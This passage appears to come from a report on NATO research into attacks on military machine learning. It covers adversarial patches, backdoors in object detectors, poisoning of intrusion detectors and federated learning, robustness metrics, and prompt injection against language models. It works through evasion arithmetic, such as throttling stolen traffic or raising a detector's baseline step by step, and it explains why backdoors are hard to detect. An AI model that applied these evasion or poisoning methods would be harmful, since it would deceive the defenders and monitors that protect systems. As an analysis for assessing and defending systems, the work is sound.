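The linear classifier with 100 inputs from the earlier example shows why a more transparent patch has to be larger. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 in the vehicle image, which scores +0.3. A solid patch can move each input it covers by 0.5, which, with weights of 0.1, lowers the score by 0.05 per input. Covering seven inputs brings the score down to −0.05 and flips the label. At half opacity, each covered input moves by only 0.25, so the patch has to cover 13 inputs, nearly twice as many. In a real network, the relationship between opacity and size is less regular, and an attacker can also choose the patch's shape and place it where it has the most effect.

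### Where the patch stops working

A patch rarely directly faces a camera on a moving vehicle or aircraft. Lennon and colleagues measured how much this matters by attacking a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained on a large public collection of everyday photographs. They chose 15 target labels in three groups of five, by how easily patches had produced each label in early trials. They varied the patch's sideways turn away from the camera (yaw), its rotation in its own plane (roll) and its distance. At each setting, they inserted the patch into 320 random test images.

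Their summary measure is the *mean Attack Success over Transformations* (mAST). For one target label it is the attack's success rate averaged over the whole range of angles or distances in the test:

(1 ÷ (b − a)) × ∫ S(φ) dφ, taken from φ = a to φ = b

S(φ) is the share of images that receive the attacker's label when the patch is at angle or distance φ. The mAST is the average of this share over the target labels. A value of 1 would mean the patch always worked at every setting.

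Lennon and colleagues also varied how much movement they allowed for in the search used to design the patch. The table gives their results for the smallest and largest amounts.

| Change in view | Variation allowed in design | Easiest five labels | Middle five | Hardest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | None | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Yaw | ±60° | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Roll | None | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
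| Roll | ±180° | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Distance | Fixed at 7 units | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Distance | 4 to 10 units | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The attacker can mostly solve the problem of roll in advance. A patch designed for one orientation succeeds almost every time in that orientation, at least for the easy and middle labels, but fails when tilted. Its score of 0.08 is equivalent to perfect success over about 29° of the full circle and no success elsewhere. If the search allows for every orientation, the patch for an easy label works most of the time whichever way up it is. Patches for the middle labels then succeed between 40% and 80% of the time, down from near-perfect success when designed for a single orientation.

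The symposium paper reported that patch success fell to zero near ±60° of yaw. More precisely, the underlying study found that success dropped steeply at about 60° and was zero by ±70° in almost every case, even for patches designed for turns of up to 60°. Lennon and colleagues think foreshortening is the reason. A flat patch looks half as wide at 60° as it does from the front, and about a third as wide at 70°, so the camera records a badly squashed pattern.

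Because of this limit, an attacker who wanted to hide a vehicle would need patches on several sides. An observer circling at ground level would be within 60° of a patch on one side for only a third of the circle. A patch on the roof could work against a drone overhead, but only while the drone looked down at more than 30° below the horizon. For a drone at 1,000 metres, that means a horizontal distance of less than about 1.7 kilometres. A poster on a wall alongside a straight road would be nearly useless against a forward-looking camera with a 60° field of view, like the simulated one in the study. By the time the car was within 60° of the poster, it would have driven too far for the camera to see the poster.

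Like the robustness metrics in the NATO survey, mAST depends on choices that a reader may not notice. For example, the yaw tests covered 180°, including the steep angles where patches fail. If they had stopped at ±60°, the best yaw score would have risen from 0.52 to as much as 0.78 with the same patches.

Lennon and colleagues also defined success strictly, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier output the exact label that the attacker had chosen. If a patch meant to produce "mailbox" made the classifier output "barrel", the attack counted as a failure. A success rate of zero at 70° therefore does not show that the classifier recognised the object correctly. An attacker who wants to hide a tank may not care which wrong label it gets, so the tests probably understate how often patches could hide one.

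### Why the field would be harder

In other respects the tests favoured the attacker, so the APL researchers expected patches to perform worse in the field. Lennon and colleagues inserted the patches into photographs digitally instead of printing them, so the patches had no faded colours, glare, dirt, creases or motion blur. The search also had full access to the classifier's structure and weights, which they call a best case for the attacker. An opponent who had to build the patch on a substitute model would probably do worse, because the patch would transfer imperfectly to the real classifier.

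Distance is likely to be an even bigger problem. In the tests, patches that appeared larger in the image worked better than those that appeared smaller, even within the range of distances used to design them. Lennon and colleagues suggest that a larger patch carries finer detail, fills more of the image and may cover the object itself. Battlefield cameras may be very far away. For a camera with a 60° field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a patch one metre across covers about 240 pixels at 7 metres, 17 pixels at 100 metres and 3 pixels at 500 metres, which is too few to preserve much of the pattern. A zoom lens would restore the detail, but the attacker would have to guess which lens the other side was using and from how far away.

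An attacker could also use an older method of concealment instead of a patch. A camouflage net works from most directions and requires no knowledge of anyone's software. RAND argues that the US Department of Defense should judge adversarial attacks by whether an opponent could carry them out in an operation and what real effect they would have. By that standard, the results suggest patches are a real but rather specialised threat. They are most dangerous when the attacker can predict the camera's position, for example at a checkpoint or on the approach to a runway.

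### A backdoor in a few hours

The symposium paper's findings on backdoors are more worrying. A researcher at Johns Hopkins APL planted one in a copy of a popular deep network in what the lab called "a matter of hours". The network then misclassified people who wore a particular trigger. Drenkow and colleagues describe the target as a common object detection model, which finds the objects in an image and labels each one.

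Separate labels make the attack more precise. If the attacker relabels only the people who wear the trigger in the training images, the model learns to mislabel the wearer but still labels everybody else in the picture correctly. The attacker also doesn't have to train a network from scratch. It can be enough to continue training a finished network on a modest set of altered images, which may take only a few hours.

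A backdoor trigger has some advantages over a patch. It can be an ordinary object, because the attacker trains the model to respond to it. To make a patch, an attacker must search for a pattern that exploits weaknesses in an existing model, and the result usually looks strange. Training can also include the trigger at many angles and distances, so the 60° limit on patches need not apply. However, the attacker needs access to the training data, the training process or the finished model before the victim uses it.

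Finding a backdoor is much harder than planting one. Mike Wolmetz, who manages APL's research on human and machine intelligence, described the vulnerabilities as "easy to insert" and "often impossible to detect". The detection method in the symposium paper achieved a best accuracy only slightly above 20%. The test presumably involved a question with more than two possible answers, such as what the trigger looks like, because guessing whether a model contained a backdoor would be right half the time if half the models were clean. Even so, a buyer could not accept or reject a model on such a result.

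Backdoors are hard to find partly because there are so many possible triggers. A square of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, allows about 10³⁰ patterns, so nobody can try them all. One common approach is to search, much as a patch attacker does, for a small pattern that pushes many different images towards the same label. If most labels require a large pattern but one requires only a tiny one, the inspector has reason to suspect a backdoor for that label.

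But clean models have weak spots too. Lennon and colleagues planted no backdoor in their classifier, yet when they included full rotation in the design, the patches for the easiest labels scored 0.81 and those for the hardest scored 0.02. An inspector who found such a gap might wrongly suspect tampering. An attacker could also defeat the search with a trigger that is neither small nor local, such as a faint tint over the whole image or two ordinary objects that must appear together.

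### The case for testing the whole system

The APL paper argued for assessing the complete system, not only the model inside it. The figures on patches show why this can matter. Suppose the drone at 1,000 metres flies at 50 metres per second towards a vehicle with a patch on its roof, and first detects the vehicle 5 kilometres away. For about 65 seconds, the drone sees the roof at too shallow an angle for the patch to work. If the software keeps following objects it has already recognised, the patch may take effect too late to make a difference. If it treats every image as new, the vehicle could disappear from the display for the next 69 seconds, while the drone passes overhead.

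The two drones could use the same classifier and get the same score in a laboratory test. The outcome would also depend on whether the drone carried a heat sensor, which might detect the engine despite any printed pattern, and on how the software combined data from the two sensors.

Assessing the whole system can also reveal dangers that a test of the model misses. An operator watching live video may notice that the software has mislabelled a soldier. An operator who monitors twenty cameras and looks at a picture only when the software raises an alert will not see the soldier, because a missed detection raises no alert. In that arrangement, the operator provides little protection despite formally making the decision.

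Testers looking for backdoors have to treat the people and companies that built the system as part of it. If they cannot find a trigger in the finished model, they can still ask where the training data came from, who could change it, and whether the model delivered is the one that passed the tests. Good answers would narrow down who could have tampered with the model, though they would not prove that it is clean. The missile detector in IST-169's mandate posed the same problem.

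A full assessment is expensive, however, because flight trials need aircraft, crews, printed patches and suitable weather. A laboratory can run thousands of images through a classifier in minutes, so a sensible compromise would be to use digital tests to find the angles and distances at which an attack might work, and then test only those in flight.

### What later work says

By 2025 the evidence on patches still came mostly from controlled conditions. The Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025) reposted the description of a US military research programme on attacks against battlefield AI. According to the description, researchers have confirmed the theoretical risks of poisoning, physical patches and model theft, but they typically test these attacks in simulations or in physical settings with "relatively pristine control".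 The APL team's 2021 reservations therefore still applied, and such tests could not show how often a patch would succeed in combat.

*From Vulnerability to Robustness*, Liu and Xu's survey of patch attacks and defences, is less cautious and describes patches as a powerful and practical threat that can consistently mislead networks in varying conditions. The APL results show that this is true for changes in roll and distance, but the yaw results are a reason not to extend it to every viewpoint. Attack methods may have improved since 2021, but an attacker using a flat printed patch still has to deal with foreshortening.

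The APL figure of about 20% for backdoors describes one method in 2021 and is not a general limit. Detectors can do considerably better on backdoors that resemble the ones their designers expected. There is less reason for optimism about an opponent who knows how the detectors work. In the 2025 NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues point to theoretical research on backdoors that no inspection of the model could detect. They conclude that if such backdoors prove practical, the remaining protection is to control access to a model throughout its life and to vet every component from outside suppliers.

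## Cyber defence, a ten-year review and demonstrator tests, 2022 to 2023

IST-163, an STO task group on deep machine learning (neural networks with many layers) for cyber defence, published its technical report in October 2022. The group wanted to use machine learning to protect military networks, whereas IST-169 studied how to protect machine learning itself, so attacks on the models were only one of IST-163's concerns. Two months earlier, the NATO Chief Scientist's office had reviewed a decade of STO research on AI, which gives an idea of how much attention such attacks received. A paper presented by IST-169 authors and colleagues in May 2023 tested robustness metrics on demonstrators, which are small working examples of military uses.

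### Machine learning as the defender

*Artificial Intelligence Review*, the Chief Scientist's overview (Granak, Reding and colleagues, 2022), described IST-163's plans before the group's report came out. It listed the group as running from June 2018 to June 2022, a year longer than usual. Members planned to pool what NATO nations knew, find the gaps between civilian products and military needs, and encourage nations to process and share data together. They also planned to adapt existing deep learning methods to cyber defence and run joint experiments on missions of military relevance. None of the listed tasks mentions attacks on the models, although "potential barriers" to using machine learning could have covered them. The finished report did discuss such attacks.

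The report compared current practice with NIST guidelines. Security guidelines typically list the jobs network defenders have to do, such as tracking equipment, finding malware and responding to incidents. Reviewing practice job by job shows where researchers have plenty of methods and where they have hardly tried, which would be hidden in a survey arranged by type of neural network. But a list of jobs gives little indication of whether the tools used for them are vulnerable to attack.

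Attacks on a network detector work rather differently from attacks on an image classifier. Software that looks for intruders often works from summaries of traffic, such as how many connections a computer makes and how much data it sends out. A very simple detector for stolen files might give each computer the score

0.05 × connections per hour + 0.3 × megabytes sent per hour − 2

and raise an alert if the score is above zero. An infected computer that makes 40 connections and sends 5 megabytes an hour scores 2 + 1.5 − 2 = +1.5. If the intruder cuts this to 20 connections and 3 megabytes, the score falls to 1 + 0.9 − 2 = −0.1, and there is no alert.

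These changes are too large for the kind of small budget ε that researchers use for images. The intruder is limited instead by the need to finish the theft, and stealing 600 megabytes now takes 200 hours instead of 120. A sensible robustness measure for this detector would therefore be how much it slows an intruder down. Here the delay is more than three days, which gives defenders time in which they might notice other signs of the intrusion.

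Intruders can also add activity, which is usually easier than giving it up. If a detector lowers its score for computers that visit many well-known websites, an intruder can generate such visits. This doesn't work against a detector whose score can only rise with more activity, but that design excludes some evidence that would help identify innocent users.

Poisoning is a particular danger for detectors that learn what is normal from the network they protect, because the intruder's own traffic becomes training data. For example, a detector might raise an alert when a computer sends more than 1.5 times its daily average for the previous week. Suppose the computer normally sends 100 megabytes a day and the intruder wants to send 1,000. A sudden jump would trigger an alert, but the intruder can raise the traffic 40% each week and pass 1,000 megabytes a day after seven weeks without triggering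 one. The defenders could compare each computer with its average from six months ago, but every legitimate change in someone's work could then raise an alert.

People at STO meetings already knew about the general problem. Participants at IST-160, a specialists' meeting on big data and AI for military decisions that concluded in 2018, described detecting poisoned data as "non-trivial" and warned that false data from outsiders would affect confidence in a tool's output. A later workshop, IST-178, considered accepting data only from a known repository, but its participants thought this might be too restrictive. This restriction is barely possible for a network detector, because its data have to come from the network that the intruder is using.

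TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, has since covered defences more fully in a 2024 white paper, *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*. The paper reviews published defences against attacks on machine learning and arranges them in a framework to show trends. It builds on a 2023 overview by Brink and colleagues, who found that AI-based systems in the cyber domain could themselves be attacked in this way.

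### Sharing without handing over the data

Nations have good reason to pool their examples of intrusions, because an intrusion that one ally sees today may reach another next month. But sharing records of military traffic is risky, because they can reveal how a network is laid out and what its defenders notice. IST-163's report discussed transfer learning and federated learning, which let nations share what a model has learned without necessarily sharing the records.

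In transfer learning, one party trains a network on a large data set, and another keeps most of that network and retrains only the last part on its own data. The reused part might have a million parameters and turn each traffic record into 64 numbers. A final layer that sorts records into "normal" and "attack" then needs 2 × 64 weights and 2 constants, or 130 parameters. A nation with a few hundred labelled attacks can train this layer, but it has far too little data to train the million parameters from scratch.

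The supplier of the borrowed part could hide a backdoor in it that makes the 64 numbers look normal whenever the trigger is present, and the nation's own layer would very likely treat them as normal. Retraining the layer would not help, because the nation's own data contain no triggers and so would not correct its response to them. If several allies start from the same public network, an opponent can download it too and use it as a substitute model for building attacks. The opponent would lack only each ally's final layer, and an attack that worked on one ally might well work on the others.

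Federated learning does not depend on a single supplier. The standard way for the central server to combine the members' models is a weighted average:

shared parameters = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × wₖ

Here wₖ is member k's parameters, nₖ is the number of records it trained on, and N is the total number of records. If three nations have 1,000,000, 100,000 and 50,000 records, their weights are 87%, 9% and 4%. If only the smallest nation has seen a new kind of attack, its parameters get only 4% of the weight in the average, and what it learned about the attack may be lost.

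The formula also relies on every member to report its record count honestly. If the smallest nation, or an intruder in its systems, reported 1,000,000 records instead of 50,000, its weight would jump from 4% to 48%. Equal weights would remove the incentive to inflate the count, but a nation with a few unreliable records would then have as much influence as one with a million good ones.

Federated learning does not keep data entirely private, because an expert can sometimes reconstruct a member's records from its update. It also makes the data harder for allies to check. SAS-111, an STO task group on data for operational analysis, recommended sharing raw data as well as finished products, partly so that others could verify the results. Federated learning rules out sharing raw data by design, so allies cannot search a nation's records for poisoned examples that the nation itself may not know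 about.

Participants at IST-160 thought researchers also had to address the legal and ethical issues of sharing data, and warned that opponents with fewer restrictions could gain an advantage. IST-173, a follow-up meeting that set out a research roadmap, called for nations to share labelled data, computing resources and evaluations. Evaluations may be the easiest to start with, because each nation could run the same attacks on its own detector, using its own traffic, and exchange only the scores. The nations would first have to agree on the attacks and the scoring formula, and even scores are sensitive if they reveal that an ally's detector is weak.

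### A decade of AI research in one review

Granak and colleagues wrote their review for a general audience, to show people across NATO what the STO had learned about AI between 2010 and 2021. They divided the research into seven themes, including algorithms, surveillance, logistics, training and unmanned vehicles. Robustness is not one of the themes, and none of the key findings in the summary mentions attacks on machine learning models.

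The subject appears mainly among the unsolved problems. The review closes with 25 short statements about work that is missing or insufficient, under nine headings. Four of the statements come under "AI Robustness":

- Little research aims to improve robustness, explainability and verification or to deploy AI in military settings.
- Researchers have not done enough to adapt verification methods to military use.
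- Changes to input data can easily compromise machine learning.
- There is too little work on changing how developers train, test and validate models so that the models resist manipulation.

Another statement, under "Resilience and AI Countermeasures", calls for research on countering an opponent's use of AI, which is a different problem from protecting one's own AI.

Counting statements is a crude measure of attention, and the share varies between chapters. Two of the three research challenges in the chapter on algorithms concern robustness or manipulated inputs, but only one of the twelve in the chapter on command, control, communications and computers mentions robustness. Searching for the word "robust" would give too high a figure, because the review often uses it in its everyday sense, as in "robust datasets".

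Timing explains part of the gap. The review draws mostly on completed research, and IST-169 was still at work.

The review helps establish where IST-169 came from. An earlier task group, IST-144, had studied ways to analyse text, images and video together. Its members argued that armed forces could trust machine learning only if they could prove that it was robust and accountable. The NLR report by de Marchi and colleagues makes the same argument in almost the same words, and Granak and colleagues name it as the rationale for IST-169. The mandate with the missile detector was therefore almost certainly IST-169's.

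The people who raised the problem were building such tools themselves. Dutch and Norwegian members of IST-144 demonstrated software that searched images and video for objects and activities. A British team extracted people, organisations and their relationships from documents, and an American team classified social media users as likely or unlikely to belong to a terrorist group. The group reported high false alarm rates on large data sets. Large numbers of false alarms are hard to avoid when the targets are rare. If 100 of a million users belong to a terrorist group and the software wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces about 10,000 false alarms.

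IST-144 recommended establishing the state of the art in robustness and accountability, especially for models too large for people to manage. IST-173 named the same subject as one of four areas for further research. IST-169 had probably started before either group finished. According to the review's main text, IST-144 ran from 2016 to 2020. The annex gives January 2015 to March 2016, but it seems to have swapped the dates of the group and the exploratory team that preceded it.

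The review is less informative about what IST-169 did. It lists the group among activities on exploiting multimedia data and gives its aim as finding out how algorithms can be understood and can use context in human situations. This description gives little indication that the group studied attacks.

Some passages are more pessimistic than the rest of the review. In the chapter on command and control, Granak and colleagues write that "AI remains a heuristic process with no current means to verify the output." This is too strong, because formal verification can prove that some small networks give the same answer when their input changes slightly. The claim is closer to the truth for the large systems that armed forces want to use. At IST-160, participants doubted that anyone could verify a system designed to keep adapting. They wanted a person to be able to step in, but recognised that this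 could slow the response. That delay might be acceptable when analysts are sorting documents, but much less so in defending against an incoming missile.

Researchers at the STO's maritime centre were already testing one kind of robustness in 2020, when they developed a neural network to separate objects of interest from clutter in active sonar. They trained it on data from two sea trials and tested it on data from a third, held at a different location and in different environmental conditions. It gave significantly fewer false alarms than the older classifiers. Testing on a separate trial is stricter than holding back part of the data from the same trial, because a network can learn the peculiarities of one stretch of sea and fail in another.

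The target in the two training trials was an echo repeater, a device that receives a sonar pulse and sends back an artificial echo. A network trained to classify such echoes as targets might also mistake a decoy that produces them for a target, and testing at a new location doesn't show whether it would. In the terms of the 2021 survey, the trials covered changes in the operational domain but not the adversarial domain.

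### From a survey to demonstrators

DeMarchi, Rijken and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Robustness Metrics for Defense of Machine Learning Systems*, moved from collecting metrics to testing them. The paper was part of the programme of ICMCIS, a conference on military communications and information systems held in Skopje on 16 and 17 May 2023. DeMarchi was also first author on the 2021 survey, and Melrose, Madahar, Aktas and Kurth worked on both. The other seven of the twelve authors were new, including Fumera, Ledda and Roli, who work at Italian universities. Roli had co-written one of the first papers on evasion attacks, in 2013, so the team now had experience of designing attacks as well as measuring their effects.

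Demonstrators can persuade a military audience more easily than formulas, because people can see the metric at work on a task they recognise. They are weaker as evidence of how a system would perform in service, partly because they involve too few tests. If a model withstands an attack on all 100 of its test images, the attack might still succeed on 3% of images in general, since a model with that failure rate would pass all 100 tests about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 images without a failure. The images would also have to resemble the ones the system will process in service.

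The paper's title suggests that metrics can also be part of a defence. In the 2021 survey, they were mainly something for developers and buyers to measure. During operations, software can also calculate a metric for each input as it arrives and flag suspicious inputs.

The linear classifier with 100 inputs shows how this could work. An image's distance from a change of label is the size of its score divided by 10, so the vehicle image, with a score of +0.3, is 0.03 away. An attacker who moves the image 0.031, just over the necessary distance, brings the score to −0.01. The altered image is 0.001 from the boundary between the labels, so software that flags everything closer than 0.01 would catch it.

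An attacker who knows about the check can make a slightly larger change. A change of 0.04 brings the score to −0.1, which puts the altered image 0.01 from the boundary, just outside the range that the software flags. The check has therefore increased the change the attacker needs from 0.03 to 0.04. A threshold of 0.03 would increase it to 0.06, but would also flag many more ordinary images. If 1% of ordinary images fell below the threshold and a camera took 10,000 an hour, the operator would get 100 false alarms every hour.

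The check would not catch a backdoor. In the earlier example, the trigger moved the vehicle's score from +0.3 to −0.7. The altered image is further from the boundary than the genuine one, so it looks safer by this measure. Anyone who relies on distance to detect attacks therefore also needs protection against tampering during training, the danger IST-169's mandate began with.

### How IST-169 ended

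IST-169's exact end date is unclear. Granak and colleagues called it ongoing in August 2022, and a three-year term that started in mid-2019 would have ended about then. STO groups often take longer, as IST-163 did. The 2023 paper may have been one of the group's last outputs.

No openly published final technical report from IST-169 is known, but the group may still have written one. According to Granak and colleagues, the STO makes only some of its papers open to everyone. Most of the AI research in their review was NATO Unclassified, which still requires a login, available to people from allied and partner nations. For reports that are NATO Restricted or above, the STO website lists only basic details, and readers have to show a need to know to get the document. The STO also publishes collections of abstracts, so outsiders can learn what a report is about without having access to it. One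 collection, NATO STO (2022), covers technical reports on subjects including synthetic biology and hiding data in information warfare.

The 2021 survey and the 2023 paper are therefore the main record of the group's work for readers without a login, and both concentrate on metrics. It is unclear how far the group got with the rest of its mandate, which covered hidden behaviour and documentation.

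### What a robustness score predicts

Common robustness metrics are poor guides to how a model will perform under a real attack. One difficulty is that researchers interpret robustness differently across domains and contexts of AI, as Corti, Balayn and colleagues found in a survey of recent research. They proposed a common terminology and sorted the methods partly by the phase of development in which they apply. The STO has the same problem on a smaller scale. Granak and colleagues warn that its groups build on national work without an approved common language, and they list the lack of agreed definitions among the obstacles to joint work.

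Even with an agreed definition, a score for one attack budget can be misleading because the attacker chooses the budget. Measuring performance over a range of budgets gives a fuller picture. The table does this for the two invented models whose distances to the nearest adversarial example appeared earlier. It assumes that both models label all ten images correctly before the attack. The probabilities are a guess about what an opponent can do.

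| Attacker's budget | Assumed probability | Model A's accuracy | Model B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| 20 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Weighting each accuracy by its probability gives 65% for Model A and 74% for Model B, but these averages can include performance too poor to be useful. If operators would switch the system off below 70% accuracy, results below that level should count as zero, which lowers A's figure to 50% and B's to 64%. If the task requires 90%, A's figure stays at 50%, because A is 100% accurate against the weakest attacker, and B's falls to zero.

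The better model therefore depends on the task and the opponent. A system that suggests which images an analyst should view first may be useful at 70%, while one that identifies aircraft for an air defence battery needs to do much better. Two armed forces could run the same attacks on the same set of models and sensibly choose different models. The calculation also makes the guess about the opponent explicit, so an intelligence officer can dispute it. A single published score at ε = 10 contains a similar guess, but readers can easily miss it.

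It is harder to set a rule for choosing attacks. According to the evidence, attacks that alter an image to a similar extent do not have similar results, so testers cannot reliably save time by grouping attacks this way and running one from each group. Leaving out any attack can change the verdict on a defence.

If three attacks each fool a model on 30 of 100 images, the model's accuracy against an opponent who can use all three depends on how much the attacks overlap. It is 70% if they all succeed on the same 30 images, and 10% if no two succeed on the same image. A test using only one of the attacks would give 70% in both cases. Demonstrators usually have room for only a few attacks, so a good result does not show how the model would do against an opponent who tries everything available.

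Most metrics also leave out how much effort an attack takes. An attack that fools a model in a second is much easier to carry out than one that needs a week, even if both succeed. Medical researchers handle similar data with survival analysis, which accounts for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. In a robustness test, those patients correspond to the images that the model has not yet been made to misclassify when time runs out.

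Say that testers attack ten images for up to 10 seconds each. Four of them change label, after 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and six hold out. The average time for the successful attacks is 3.75 seconds, but this ignores the six images that resisted longest. Survival analysis counts all the time the attacker spent, which is 15 seconds on the four images and 60 on the others. If the chance of success is the same in every second, the estimate is

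4 successes ÷ 75 seconds = 0.053 per second

or one success for about every 19 seconds of effort.

Developers can compare this figure with the effort a defence requires. If ten more hours of training raised the attacker's average from 19 seconds to 38, the defence would double the measured robustness but be nearly useless, because an attacker can easily spend another 19 seconds. The same doubling could be valuable against an intruder who would then have to stay hidden in a network for 240 hours instead of 120.

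The assumption of a constant chance is weak because some images may never change label within the budget, however long the attack runs, and the estimate then makes them look more vulnerable than they are. The result also applies only to the attack and computer the testers used, and a faster attack would lower the figure.

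## Generative AI, target recognition and counter-AI, 2024 to 2026

After IST-169's last known paper, in 2023, researchers in several STO committees studied attacks on machine learning, usually as one concern among many. Information systems specialists turned to generative AI. Sensor specialists worked on recognising targets in radar images and taught a course that touched on counter-AI, or measures against an opponent's AI. The Human Factors and Medicine committee (HFM) studied how people can keep control of military AI. Of the task groups known to be active, only IST-215 and IST-221 have AI security or adversarial attacks in their titles.

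### Generative AI in Wachtberg

IST and HFM held IST-HFM-225, a specialists' meeting on military applications of generative AI, in Wachtberg, Germany, from 18 to 20 March 2025, according to the Belgian Royal Military Academy's *IST-HFM-225*.

At least one talk covered attacks. Messier 42's *Rethinking Trust* (2025), a company's note on its own presentation, lists inputs designed to deceive surveillance and targeting systems, data poisoned through compromised sensors, theft of a model's decision logic, and prompt injection. The company proposed dividing the necessary protection into five areas: the model, the running software, the data, the supply chain and governance. The note describes no experiments.

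Most of the controls Messier 42 recommends are familiar from ordinary computer security, such as isolating programs from one another, giving each its own identity and replacing credentials regularly. They limit what an attacker gains by fooling the model. If a model that drafts supply orders has no credentials to send them, a successful attack produces a bad draft, which an officer can still reject.

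Ordinary cybersecurity controls don't prevent an attacker from deceiving a model. In *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise*, Trifiletti quotes Christina Liaghati of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, who thinks traditional cybersecurity reduces these risks much less than people assume. She is clearly right about a target recogniser deceived by a printed patch, because the attacker never accesses the computer. But for a language model connected to a supply system, ordinary controls may matter more than any change to the model.

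In another talk, *Countering AI-augmented Influence Operations*, Tinn, Schroeder and Lutz (2025) proposed a framework for developing defences against propaganda campaigns that use AI. A related task group, HFM-IST-SCI-410, was due to start in April 2025 and evaluate simulators of information operations and social media, according to *Navrhy novych aktivit NATO STO podzim 2024* (2024), a Czech list of proposed activities. Adversarial machine learning is relevant here because software that detects machine-written posts is itself a classifier, and a propagandist can evade it by posting many versions of a message and keeping the ones that stay up.

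### Harmless reports that reveal a plan

Messier 42 also raised a danger that the earlier NATO work on classifiers hardly addressed. Routine reports that reveal nothing individually can expose an army's priorities or preparations when software analyses them together.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the odds that a brigade is about to move are 1 to 100. Ten routine reports are in circulation, among them a large bread order and a batch of cancelled dental appointments, and each is twice as likely to appear if the brigade is about to move. Each report therefore doubles the odds. One report raises the probability from about 1% to 2%, which is useless to an opponent. All ten together give

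2¹⁰ ÷ 100 = 10.24 to 1

or a probability of 91%. The calculation assumes that the reports are independent. If they came in pairs with a common cause, only five would count, and the probability would be 24%.

Armies classify documents one at a time, and all ten of these reports could correctly be marked unclassified. Someone using a language model that can search the whole archive might still learn whether the brigade was preparing to move. An opponent would need only access to the model, or the reports and a model of its own, and could do this without an adversarial example. Dividing the archive into compartments helps, but much of the model's usefulness to a headquarters comes from combining scattered documents.

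### Answers that change from day to day

For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), Johansson and Riihonen asked Microsoft Copilot, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, what armed forces could use it for. They presented the results at IST-209, an STO symposium held in Oeiras, Portugal, on 13 and 14 May 2025. Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, Copilot made different suggestions for no apparent reason. They regard this inconsistency as a major concern for any military use.

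Copilot's answers about its own security also depended on the questioning. Its answers listed prompt injection and other attacks among the risks of giving a model sensitive data, and included the suggestion that a language model could help guard against them. After further questions, its answer changed to say that IT professionals and access controls were better suited. Vendors have since replaced that model several times, so the answers are dated, but they are still a good reason not to treat a model's output about its own safety as evidence.

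The variation matters for security because a language model normally chooses each next word partly by chance, so an attack that fails once may succeed on a later attempt. If it succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A tester who tried the attack once would probably see it fail. The average score over many prompts would be an excellent-looking 99%, but an opponent who kept trying for an afternoon would almost certainly get through. A useful test report therefore has to give the number of attempts the attacker was allowed, just as a report on an image classifier has to give the perturbation budget ε.

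The task group SAS-SCI-207 is studying how to evaluate such models. It belongs to the committees for system analysis and for systems concepts and integration, and it runs from 25 January 2025 to 27 January 2028, according to the Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO RTG SAS-SCI-207*. Its members want to develop a repeatable method, usable across NATO nations, for assessing and comparing language technologies. They also plan to study one use in depth and find out what equipment and arrangements nations need to work on AI together. The published objectives mention capabilities and limitations but not attacks.

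The group probably grew out of SAS-HFM-ET-FM, an exploratory team whose subject and timing both fit. Johansson and Riihonen describe that team as recently completed. It studied how well commercial language models suited military work, stressed that the models need accurate knowledge of military jargon, and planned to propose a task group.

SAS-SCI-207 is easy to confuse with IST-207 because each committee numbers its own activities. IST-207 follows commercial large language models and looks for military uses for them. Its members are wary of hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, and of political bias. It was under way in early 2025, but its end date is unclear.

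Comparing language models fairly takes more questions than one might expect. Suppose two models answer 80% and 84% of 200 questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 200) = 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be luck. The testers would need about 740 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Writing 740 good questions about military logistics is slow work for a few volunteers from different ministries.

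They would also have to decide whether to publish the questions. Other nations need the questions to repeat a test, but once they are online, companies may train new models on them, deliberately or not, which would raise scores without any real improvement. Keeping the questions within NATO would prevent this only if nobody sent them to a commercial cloud service during testing. Johansson and Riihonen found that such services could already support many military uses but raised severe concerns about operational security.

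### Targets that can change their appearance

SET-283 is the sensors committee's group on recognising targets in radar images. It is unclear whether its members tested their classifiers against deliberate deception. Such testing is very important for radar because an opponent can change a radar image cheaply and without knowing anything about the software.

Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes it collects along a flight path into an image of the ground. Metal corners look very bright because they send the radar pulse straight back. Sailors hang up reflectors built on this principle so that ships will see their boats. For a reflector made of three triangular plates at right angles, the maximum radar cross-section, which measures how large an object appears to the radar, is

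σ = 4πa⁴ ÷ 3λ²

where a is the length of the edges that meet in the corner and λ is the wavelength. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres and edges of 30 centimetres, σ is about 38 square metres. Halving the edges divides it by 16, to 2.4 square metres.

Suppose a vehicle 6 metres long and 3 metres wide has a radar cross-section of 10 square metres, and the radar can distinguish details of 30 centimetres. The vehicle covers 20 × 10 = 200 pixels, which contribute 0.05 square metres each on average. One reflector of the larger size adds 38 square metres to roughly one pixel, about 750 times the average. Like a sticker on a road sign, the reflector is a small change in the ℓ₀ norm but a large one in the ℓ∞ norm, so a classifier trained to resist faint changes across the whole image has no particular protection against it.

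A reflector like this, however, works well only within about 20° of the direction it faces, so an opponent needs several to hide a vehicle's type from all sides. Reflectors also make the vehicle easier to find, which an army may accept if it wants to pass off a missile launcher as a lorry, but not if it wants to hide the launcher. A better measure of robustness for radar would therefore be the number and size of the reflectors an opponent needs, perhaps with a separate figure for nets that absorb radar waves.

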